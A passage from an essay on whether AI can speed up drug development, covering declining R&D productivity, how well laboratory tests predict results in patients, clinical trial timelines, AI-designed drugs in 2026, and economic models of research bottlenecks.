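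*Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay by Scannell, treats the old drugs as arguably the most important cause of the decline. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper and works as well as before. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent today. A new antidepressant would have to compete with many cheap ones, so companies turn to diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, where research has usually failed. Companies may still be able to find new blood pressure drugs, but they have little reason to look for them, so part of the decline is a result of earlier success.

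The measure is also crude, because it counts a COVID vaccine and a cancer drug with a marginal benefit as one new drug each.

The decline stopped around 2010. Regulators had been approving 20 to 30 drugs a year, and they now approve roughly twice as many. Scannell thinks genetics helped most, because it lets researchers identify patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause and build good laboratory tests for that disease. Many of these diseases are rare, and the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so the benefit to health has probably grown less than the number of approvals.

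### How well laboratory tests predict effects in people

Scannell and Bosley think the better tools achieved so little because they sped up the wrong step. Researchers can't try every compound in patients, so they first test compounds on proteins, cells and animals. Such a test has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds in nearly the same order as trials in patients would. Scannell and Bosley measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

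A simplified version of their model shows why ρ matters so much. If test scores and effects in patients both follow a bell curve, then

expected effect of the best-scoring compound = ρ × its score,

with both measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The best of 1,000 compounds scores 3.24 on average. With ρ at 0.4, its expected effect is 0.4 × 3.24 ≈ 1.30. Testing 10,000 compounds raises the top score to only 3.85 and the expected effect to 1.54. Raising ρ to 0.5 while still testing 1,000 compounds gives 1.62. To do as well with the weaker test, the company would have to try more than 20,000 compounds.

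Scannell and Bosley find the same thing in their fuller model, where an increase of 0.1 in ρ usually improves decisions more than testing ten times as many compounds. In one example, researchers put candidates through four tests in a row, and only the top tenth pass each one. If every correlation is 0.9, they screen 22 candidates for each good drug they find, and 9 percent of the candidates that pass all four tests are bad. If every correlation is 0.3, those figures rise to about 739 candidates and 52 percent.

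They also hypothesize about why predictive validity may have fallen. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure worked well, so companies used them to find good drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little use for the tests. The tests still in heavy use are for diseases in which they predict poorly, and researchers can keep using a bad test for decades because it never finds the drug that would make it unnecessary. The model shows how much a decline in validity would matter, but it can't show that one happened, because companies rarely know how well their tests correlate with results in patients.

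Other evidence suggests that many current tests are poor. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomized trials in people. For stroke, it reports no evidence that animal results carry over, despite massive investment.

Companies also have weak incentives to build better tests. A company can patent a molecule, but once an early trial proves that a biological mechanism works, competitors can exploit the mechanism without having paid for the test that revealed it. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials in 2018 based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. If AI makes molecules even cheaper, it could encourage companies to run more trials based on inadequate models.

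### From a target to an approved drug

A project usually begins with a target, such as a protein whose activity seems to drive the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then refine it until it is potent, safe in animals and able to reach the right part of the body. Trials in people follow, in three phases. The trade group BIO analyzed the trials of 2011 to 2020 and found these averages:

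| Stage | Main purpose | Average time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose | 2.3 years | 52 percent |
| Phase 2 | See whether the drug seems to work | 3.6 years | 29 percent |
| Phase 3 | Confirm that it works and is safe | 3.3 years | 58 percent |
| Regulatory review | Decide on approval | 1.3 years | 91 percent |

Of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 52 reach phase 2, 15 reach phase 3 and 8 win approval. More drugs fail in phase 2 than in all later stages combined. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether the idea behind a drug is right, so these failures mostly reflect a knowledge bottleneck.

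AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives different rates for the three phases, 70, 33 and 25 to 30 percent, and attributes them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. An older FDA article gives almost the same numbers as shares of all the drugs that start phase 1. On that reading, more than a quarter of the drugs that started phase 1 used to get through phase 3, compared with about 9 percent in BIO's data. This would fit Scannell and Bosley's statement that today's candidates fail more often than those of the 1970s.

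According to the tracker, a phase 1 trial lasts several months and a phase 2 trial lasts at most about two years. BIO's averages are longer because they include the time companies spend planning, raising money, and waiting for permission to start the next trial.

Research before clinical trials also involves many waits. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists grants that take 12 to 18 months to award, mice that take many months to breed, and ethics boards that take months to approve a study. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up whose laboratory goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours, largely because it keeps its own mice, gets experiments approved in advance, and has veterinarians on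 standby.

This list, though, combines biological delays, such as waiting for mice to grow, with waits for people to do cognitive labor, such as reviewing grants, checking ethics forms and negotiating contracts between universities. AI could do much of that labor within hours if the institutions allowed it to. Blekhman's 5 percent is an illustration, and the share of research time that AI could affect is probably larger.

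### Could a trial take one year?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that clinical trials will become much faster as AI designs better drugs, and might take one year. Teslo replies that Amodei has confused a drug's chance of success, which is about one in ten when it enters trials, with how long a trial takes. Researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for results, however good the drug is.

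She also responds to the suggestion that trials will become a formality once AI can predict their results. Large late trials mainly confirm that a drug works, but AI can't predict their results without a great deal of data from people. Much of that data has to come from small early trials, which are run largely to learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds.

The skeptic is right to distinguish success from speed, but the distinction limits the skeptic's conclusion. Suppose companies start trials of 100 drugs a year, 8 of them eventually succeed, and each takes about ten years. If AI doubles the success rate, patients will eventually get 16 new drugs a year instead of 8, even if no trial gets faster. The slow trials only delay the improvement by about ten years, so they are a strong objection to a forecast for 2032 but a much weaker one to a forecast for 2050.

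Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, especially in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for osteoporosis drugs, which uses rats whose ovaries have been removed. In phase 3 trials, drugs for the disease succeed 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are uncommon even in women at high risk, so a phase 3 trial typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo concludes that the cost of proving a benefit drove investors away, even though the science was good.

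Scannell's argument about generic drugs suggests another explanation. Alendronate, an effective osteoporosis pill, lost its American patent in 2008 and now costs very little. A new drug competing with it would have struggled to earn back its costs even if trials had been cheaper. The case shows that a good animal test isn't enough to attract investment, but it doesn't show how much of the problem was the cost of trials and how much was competition from generics.

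Amodei's best reply is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to see a difference. A drug with a large effect needs far fewer. Suppose 6 percent of women in a trial would break a bone within three years on a placebo. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit, a trial would need about this many participants:

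| New drug | Compared with | Fractures in the two groups | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 30 percent of fractures | Placebo | 4.2 and 6 percent | 4,700 |
| Prevents 70 percent | Placebo | 1.8 and 6 percent | 660 |
| Prevents 70 percent | An existing drug that prevents half | 1.8 and 3 percent | 5,100 |

The better drug needs about a seventh as many participants as the weaker one. It could even be tested in a single year, with about 2,000 people. So Amodei is right about a very good drug tested against a placebo. But a decent existing treatment makes new drugs harder to test, as well as harder to sell. Once such a treatment exists, doctors often can't ethically give high-risk patients a placebo, and most of the better drug's advantage disappears.

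Safety also requires a minimum number of patients in a trial, no matter how well the drug works. If none of 660 patients suffers a particular side effect, the side effect could still affect as many as 1 in 220 patients. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib cut hip fractures by about half in a trial of some 16,000 women, but it also increased the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it in 2016. A trial of 660 women would almost certainly have been too small to reveal the added strokes.

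Past successes show how fast a trial can go. Pfizer began its main COVID vaccine trial in July 2020 and had American authorization by December. The trial produced a result within months because the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases and people were catching the virus every day. It still needed more than 40,000 participants. Imatinib, the leukemia drug, worked in nearly every patient who got an adequate dose in its first trial. It went from its first patient in 1998 to American approval in 2001 in just under three years, which is very fast but still nearly three times as long as Amodei's year.

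A one-year trial is therefore plausible for a powerful drug against a disease that progresses quickly, but not for a drug that prevents dementia or slows aging, unless researchers can measure a surrogate instead of the outcome itself.

### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint can shorten a trial. A trial of an osteoporosis drug could measure bone density after a year or two instead of waiting for enough fractures among thousands of women. The trial could also be much smaller, because researchers can measure bone density in every participant, while only a few break a bone.

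A drug can improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride increased the bone density of women's spines by about 35 percent over four years. It didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and women who took it had more fractures elsewhere, because the new bone was dense but weak. Researchers can trust a surrogate only after comparing it with real outcomes in many trials, preferably of different kinds of drugs.

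Much of that comparison is analysis, which AI could do quickly. But the effort to get regulators to accept bone density took twelve years. The data were scattered among the companies that had run the trials, nobody had much reason to pay for the work because every competitor could use the result, and the regulatory process was long and unclear. Teslo blames these obstacles rather than a lack of scientific ability. An AI system could have cleaned the data in days once it had them, but someone would still have had to persuade the companies to share them.

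Surrogates affect which diseases companies work on as well as how long trials take. In a 2015 study of cancer research that Teslo cites, regulators accepted surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent. Blood cancers may also have attracted money for other reasons, such as being easier to sample, but companies do lose patent life with every year of testing. If AI improves drug candidates and trials stay slow, companies will probably use it mostly where results come quickly, and work on aging will lag.

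### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. People disagree about which drugs fit that description, because AI might choose the target, design the molecule, or only predict how the molecule will behave.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the American company Nimbus discovered using physics-based simulation and machine learning. According to BioPharma Dive, the Japanese company Takeda agreed in December 2022 to pay $4 billion for it. In the phase 3 trials reported by AJMC (2026), 52 to 61 percent of patients had at least a 90 percent improvement in their psoriasis score. The FDA is expected to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

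Zasocitinib is good evidence that better chemistry can help patients. It blocks TYK2, an immune protein that an existing pill, Sotyktu, also blocks. In a direct comparison, 35 percent of psoriasis patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu. That is a larger gain from a better molecule than Scannell's emphasis on better tests could lead one to expect. Others had already shown that blocking TYK2 works, so the drug didn't depend on computers discovering a new cause of psoriasis, and Takeda faced less risk that the biology was wrong. Even with that advantage and a result that doctors can see within 16 weeks, the FDA's decision will come more than four years after Takeda agreed to buy the drug.

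Rentosertib is a more ambitious case, because AI chose both the target and the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine (2026) tested it for 12 weeks in 71 patients in China. The amount of air patients could exhale after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the group with the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group.

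This result is encouraging but weak. The trial divided 71 patients among four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people, and the published confidence intervals of these two groups overlap. The trial was designed mainly to check safety. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico is going straight to phase 3 in China without the usual larger phase 2 trial. Skipping that trial saves time but leaves more uncertainty for the last and most expensive stage.

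The phase 3 trial started in July 2026 and will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each. That treatment period matches the one-year trial Amodei imagines, but the full schedule is much longer. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico expects to enroll the last patient in November 2028, see initial results in December 2029, and win approval in September 2030 if all goes well. Enrollment would therefore take more than twice as long as each patient's treatment. AI might shorten enrollment by searching hospital records for eligible people, if hospitals allow it and the patients agree to take part.

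Insilico identified rentosertib's target at the end of 2019, so the drug would take nearly eleven years from then to reach approval. The company says it usually needs 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate ready for animal safety studies, while the traditional process takes 2.5 to 4 years. AI therefore saves about one to three years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after that stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

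Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has much more money but hasn't reported a drug in trials. In February 2026 it announced that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting molecular structures, on a hard test of how drugs fit into proteins. When it raised $5 billion in November, it described its results as preclinical and said the money would help move its first drugs toward trials. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, had hoped in January 2025 to have drugs in trials by the end of that year.

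The best-known estimate of success rates for AI-discovered drugs comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted completed trials in 2024. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the ordinary rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is close to the ordinary rate, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. One would expect this pattern if AI improves molecules more than it improves the choice of target, because phase 1 mostly tests how safely a molecule behaves in the body and phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps.

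Combining a phase 1 rate of 21 in 24 with BIO's rates for the later stages would raise the overall chance of approval from 8 to 13 percent. If the phase 2 rate really were 40 percent, the overall chance would be 18 percent. Either would be a large improvement, but most drugs would still fail. The evidence since then consists mainly of results for individual drugs. Zasocitinib has succeeded in phase 3, while AIAIAI.FYI mentions one AI drug whose developer dropped it in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2. These are too few results to show whether AI-designed drugs do better in late trials.

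### Learning what happens in the body

AI's progress in chemistry doesn't necessarily carry over to biology. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AI is strongest with single molecules, which are furthest from disease in a whole person. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that biologists had collected in a public archive over decades. Nobody has a comparable archive of how tumors grow and respond to treatment, and some of that data can be collected only as fast as people age.

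The computer scientist Emma Pierson makes a similar argument in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). She carries a mutation that raises her risk of cancer, so a fast cure would benefit her, but she doesn't expect one. AI has done best in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can practice without limit and get exact feedback. In cancer research, data are finite and ethics limit experiments on people, according to AI Brief's summary of her essay, *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026). She adds that most AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

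Her comparison explains why success in mathematics is poor evidence about cancer. But AI may not need unlimited experiments to help, since people have found drugs with very limited data, and AI might learn more than people do from the data that already exist. In 2024 Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics supported their target. Genetic variation provides a natural experiment, since people born with a less active version of a protein can show what a drug that blocks it might do. Finding such evidence in databases and medical records takes a lot of reading and analysis. AI could do that work and raise predictive validity without waiting for a new trial.

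Several researchers want to train AI to predict how living cells will respond to a drug or a mutation. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka considers this the key to finding good drug targets. She proposes looking for mechanisms shared by many apparently unrelated diseases, which would let researchers collect useful training data for all of them together.

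Markov Bio takes a more radical position in its essay, arguing that biologists have spent too long seeking explanations that people can understand and should instead train models that can control cells, whether or not anyone understands how. Tools for collecting the data are improving quickly. The price of sequencing fell almost a hundredfold between 2010 and 2022, and single-cell experiments now cover millions of cells at once. But despite its optimism, Markov Bio identifies a physical bottleneck in the supply of experimental systems, such as lab-grown cells and tissues, that behave enough like a human body. If the cells used to train a model respond differently from patients, the model will also predict patients' responses poorly.

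Early trials in people provide better data, and Teslo argues that countries could run many more of them. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA must review a company's plans before it gives a new drug to the first person. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a study. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. A faster start would not shorten a five-year fracture trial, but it would let researchers find out sooner which of AI's predictions were wrong and use those results to train the next model.

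## Mathematical models of research with bottlenecks

Teslo and Amodei agree that trials slow drug research, but they disagree about how much faster it could go if intellectual work cost almost nothing and trials stayed slow. Economists have models for estimating this numerically, but the results depend heavily on a few inputs that nobody has measured well.

### Faster projects and more projects

Suppose a hypothetical drug needs 4 years of laboratory work, 7 years of trials and 1 year of regulatory review. If AI makes the laboratory work instant, development takes 8 years instead of 12, making it 1.5 times as fast. Even a much smarter AI couldn't shorten development further by speeding up laboratory work, because that work already takes no time.

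AI could also make trials more likely to succeed. If the success rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, each drug still takes 12 years, but companies get three times as many drugs from the trials they start. (Real trials take longer and succeed slightly less often than in this example.) Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year:

| Change | Years from start to approval | New drugs a year, eventually |
|---|---|---|
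| None | 12 | 10 |
| Instant laboratory work | 8 | 10 |
| Success rate of 30 percent | 12 | 30 |
| Twice as many drugs in trials | 12 | 20 |
| All three | 8 | 60 |

Instant laboratory work brings each drug to patients four years sooner, but it doesn't increase the number of drugs per year unless companies also start more trials. Doubling the number of trials requires about twice as many patients and twice as much money, while raising the success rate requires no more of either. A forecast that AI will make drug research "three times faster" could mean shorter development times, more trials, or a higher success rate, which would have very different results for somebody who is ill now.

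Running more projects at once can't always make up for each project being slow. If researchers need the results of one drug's trials to design the next drug, three rounds take 36 years, or 24 with instant laboratory work, however many teams are available. Amodei thinks many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on each other in this way, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

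### Progress as an average of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general model. (He is not the Charles Jones who studied health spending with Hall.) He divides research into many tasks, such as reading papers, designing molecules and running experiments, and treats the rate of progress as an average of what researchers get done at each task:

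progress = k · (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at a task and k is a constant. The number θ (theta) determines what kind of average this is. Suppose researchers have an output of 1 at half of the tasks and 100 at the other half:

| θ | Kind of average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 50.5 |
| Close to 0 | Geometric | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 |
| Extremely negative | The smallest value | 1 |

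The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Economists call this complementarity. Jones assumes that θ is below zero in research and uses −1 in most of his examples.

At θ = −1, the average works like average speed on a journey. A driver who covers half the distance at 1 mile an hour can't average more than 2, even if the other half takes no time. Jones (2026) summed up this effect in a talk, *AI in Research & Development*, as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." The drug timeline follows the same rule as the journey because its stages come one after another.

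Besides θ, the model needs the share of tasks that machines do and how productive machines are at those tasks. "Machines" includes AI, microscopes, centrifuges and other equipment. Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines to make as much progress as possible.

### What better machines can achieve

The model quantifies the marginal returns to intelligence that Amodei asks about. If machines become 1 percent more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending. About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to labor, so Jones puts the machines' share at one-third. This overstates AI's share, because much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials.

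The calculation for a large improvement is short when θ = −1. Call 1/r the "drag" of a task, so that a task with low output has high drag. In a laboratory that divides its budget well, each task's share of the total drag equals its share of spending. Machines therefore cause one-third of the drag. If they become infinitely productive, two things happen:

1. The drag falls to two-thirds of its old level, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast.
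2. The laboratory no longer has to pay for machine tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on the tasks people do.

Together these make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. That is the most the laboratory can gain from better machines if people keep doing all the tasks they do now.

Much of this gain comes well before machines are infinitely productive. By the same formula, making machines twice as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1.23, making them ten times as productive by 1.68, and making them a hundred times as productive by 2.04.

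AI also can't do everything that research machines do. For example, it may design an experiment perfectly without making the centrifuge spin faster. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, it affects one-sixth of spending, and infinite productivity on those tasks makes progress only 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast.

### Taking over tasks from people

AI can do much more if it also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines and θ = −1, the calculation becomes

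maximum speed-up = 1 / (remaining share)²

where the remaining share is the part of today's spending that goes to tasks the machines still can't do. If AI automates 25 percent of human research tasks, people keep three-quarters of the tasks that now take two-thirds of spending. The remaining share is one-half, and the maximum speed-up is 4. If AI automates 90 percent, the remaining share is one-fifteenth, and the maximum is 225.

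Jones's two figures are based on the assumption that every research machine becomes infinitely productive, including physical equipment such as centrifuges. The last column below applies his formula to a laboratory where half of the machine spending goes to equipment that AI can't improve.

| Human tasks automated | Maximum if all machines become infinitely productive | Maximum if half of machine spending is unaffected |
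|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50 percent | 9 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 225 | 18 |

Ordinary equipment makes little difference while people do most of the work, but it becomes the main bottleneck once AI has taken over nearly all the work, and the maximum falls from 225 to 18. The larger number holds only if laboratory equipment also becomes infinitely productive, so applying it to medicine requires an explanation of how AI would make that happen.

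Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to a tenfold speed-up. With θ at −1, Jones finds that this is impossible until AI takes over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. If AI takes over 60 percent of them, machines must become about 100 times as productive to reach that speed-up, and at 80 percent, about 10 times. If half of the spending on machines goes to ones that AI can't improve, the threshold rises to 78 percent of human tasks. In this model, a somewhat better AI that can do more kinds of work speeds up research more than a far more intelligent one that can do only a few.

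### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All of these figures change a lot with θ. At θ = −0.5, the maximum speed-ups of 4 and 225 rise to 8 and 3,375. If θ is extremely negative, they fall to 2 and 15.

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who compared the impact of teams' papers and patents with the members' individual records. They found that a team's impact tends to be closer to that of its weaker members. For example, if one scientist's papers usually get 100 citations and another's get 10, the harmonic average is about 18 and the ordinary average is 55. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. It was below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the typical field.

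Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people in a team, not the machines. He argues that the same principles apply, but a weak co-author and a slow experiment may hold back research to different degrees. Even excellent analysis can't replace the years it takes to see whether a drug prevents dementia, so the bottleneck could be stronger than it would be at −1. It could also be weaker, because a better analyst can choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them.

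Research on AI itself allows a more direct comparison between people and machines because it needs both researchers and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily one can replace the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With so little data, the answer depended on how they set up the model. One version implied that researchers and computing power are good substitutes, and the other implied that they are strong complements.

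*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses a similar formula with θ at −0.2. It finds that an unlimited supply of AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power could speed up AI research by a factor of about 30. Giving researchers and computing power equal weight in the formula roughly reproduces that figure. With the same weights, θ at −1 would also imply a bottleneck, but would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2.

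Jones also uses historical examples to argue that bottlenecks are strong. His computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, and such calculations are a large part of economics, but economists don't seem to understand the economy thousands of times better. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, but many questions in astronomy and biology are still open. These examples are good evidence against the idea that one enormous improvement makes a whole field advance dramatically faster. But they can't show whether θ is −1 or −0.5 because, as Jones says, nobody has a good measure of progress in economics.

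### How many of a medical scientist's tasks could AI do?

The share of tasks that AI can automate matters as much as θ, and the evidence about it is also rough. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists. It judged that 6 of them, such as writing papers, applying for grants and setting standard drug dosages, require only abstract reasoning. Only one of the five tasks the survey ranks as most important was in this group. The other four included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely.

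Six of 14 is 43 percent. If AI automated that share of human tasks and did them infinitely well, the formula with θ = −1 would give a maximum speed-up of 6.9 times, or 3.3 times if half of the machine spending were unaffected.

This assumes that each task on the list takes an equal share of spending, which is surely wrong. Three of the six tasks are teaching, advising other professionals and helping to develop health standards. Automating those would free some of a scientist's time but wouldn't directly advance an experiment.

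However, the labels are guesses from 2025 and are now out of date. Epoch AI rejected some tasks because they required not only abstract reasoning but also long projects, complex software or images, and AI agents have since become much better at this kind of work. Planning studies, developing research methods, studying how the body works and investigating the causes of disease all involve a lot of thinking, though they also depend on experiments. If AI can now do all four, its share rises to 10 of 14 and the maximum speed-up rises to 28 times, or 7.8 times if half of the machine spending is unaffected. That is probably too generous, because somebody still has to carry out the studies that AI plans.

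Most of the other four tasks involve physical work. Amodei expects AI to direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. Robots already do repetitive jobs such as moving liquids between tubes. They would have to handle animals and unusual tissue samples reliably before all the tasks could count as automated.

Lists of a scientist's tasks don't include waiting for a patient's disease to progress. Automating all 14 tasks would make medical research much cheaper and let companies run more projects, but it wouldn't shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years.

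### Why mathematics has moved faster

AI advanced very fast in mathematics in 2026, solving famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Jones's model helps explain why this progress doesn't translate directly to medicine. Almost every task in mathematics is cognitive labor, so a very capable AI can do nearly all of them. The bottlenecks can be just as strong as in biology and still slow progress very little, because AI can remove them. Jones says AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but the gain may be modest in drug development and particle physics.

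Answers are also much easier to check in mathematics than in medicine. Jones points out that a score of 98 percent is excellent on an exam but disastrous for a rocket if the other 2 percent makes it crash. An AI that makes occasional mistakes can still be very useful to mathematicians, because it can try a thousand proofs while software checks each formal proof line by line and rejects the bad ones. A company can't test that many drugs in patients, and a wrong prediction about a drug may come to light only after years of trials.

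Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that however fast computers become, people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. AI's success in mathematics is evidence that it can take over some of the more creative weak links, including in medicine, but not that it can speed up tests in patients.

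### Working around a bottleneck

The model takes the list of tasks and the value of θ as given. Amodei expects AI to change both over time. He accepts that experiments, data and regulation will severely limit AI at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways around them. For example, it might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help design a better system of clinical trials.

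*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a similar objection to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which models weak links in the whole American economy. In that model, new ideas improve all tasks in a general way, but Coey expects people to aim their research at whatever is holding them back, because that is where the profit is. He also thinks AI could make it easier for scientists to combine earlier discoveries, which would change numbers that the model treats as fixed.

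The formula can fail because it leaves out tasks that nobody can yet do at a useful speed. Weather forecasting is an example. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published an attempt to calculate the weather from the laws of physics. His six-hour forecast took weeks of arithmetic and was badly wrong. If a weather service of that time spent 5 percent of its budget on calculation, the formula would have predicted that free arithmetic could speed up its progress by only 11 percent. But computers made a new kind of forecasting possible, and it improved on the old methods by far more than that.

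In the invented drug timeline, the equivalent would be a reliable surrogate endpoint. If AI found one that cut trials from 7 years to 2, the timeline would shrink from 12 years to 7. With instant laboratory work as well, it would shrink to 3 years, a quarter of the original. Either change alone achieves much less, so the value of shortening trials rises as the rest of research gets faster. That supports Coey's point about incentives. But researchers would first have to validate the surrogate by going through the slow process at least once more.

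Amodei also replies that a few discoveries matter much more than the rest. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks scientists could make them at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, frequently on small budgets, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

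The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers worked out what the system was for only after they had sequenced enough viruses to recognize pieces of viral DNA inside bacteria. They published those matches in 2005 and turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Some of the 25 years was therefore spent waiting for data that even a cleverer scientist in 1990 would have needed to make the connection. Regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR-based treatment, for inherited blood disorders, until 2023, 11 years after the gene-editing tool was developed. Hindsight also makes it easy to see which neglected idea deserved attention, and people rarely list the neglected ideas that went nowhere.

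Even if Amodei is right about the tenfold increase, its effect on medicine depends on how the discoveries combine with other work. If new tools account for half of progress and arrive ten times as fast while everything else stays the same, the overall speed-up is 5.5 times using an ordinary average and 1.8 times using a harmonic one. Amodei believes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries, which would favor the higher figure. His view seems more plausible for laboratory science than for clinical trials.

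Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer a model that falls between these views. They treat AI as a better way to search through possible combinations of ideas or molecules, which helps researchers rather than replacing them. They divide research into stages, and AI helps much more at some than at others. It is already strong at design, as AlphaFold shows, while its help with choosing good questions is subtler.

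### When ideas get harder to find

Jones's figures describe only how much faster progress would be immediately after AI improves. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the gain shrinks over time.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this by measuring research productivity, which they define as the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity in the economy has grown no faster, so research productivity has fallen. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

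For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved from a disease with the number of scientific publications about it. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per published cancer trial fell from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people to just over 1. For heart disease, the number of trials rose 24-fold between 1968 and 2011, but the years of life saved showed no large trend.

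These measures are crude. Bloom and colleagues found that cancer research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006 when they counted all publications, and by a factor of 4.8 when they counted only trials. Their cancer figures also rely on five-year survival, which earlier diagnosis inflates. If that bias grew over time, the true decline was steeper than measured.

Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, found a more basic problem, which is that the usual keyword searches also count articles that only discuss trials, such as literature reviews, and these have become much more common. Using a language model trained to identify real trials, they found about 150,000 publications from 2010 to 2022, with no increase in the number per year. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that drug research has become less productive since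 2010. That agrees with Scannell's observation that the long decline in new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. The new count casts doubt on the method used by Bloom and colleagues, but their medical data end in 2006 or 2011, so it doesn't show what happened in the decades they studied.

There is a simple reason to expect medical progress to get harder. Bloom and colleagues calculate the gain from a treatment by multiplying three numbers: the share of deaths that a disease causes, the years of life each victim loses, and the percentage by which mortality from the disease falls. Suppose a disease causes 20 percent of deaths and each victim loses 15 years. A 10 percent fall in its mortality then adds

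0.20 × 15 × 0.10 = 0.3 years

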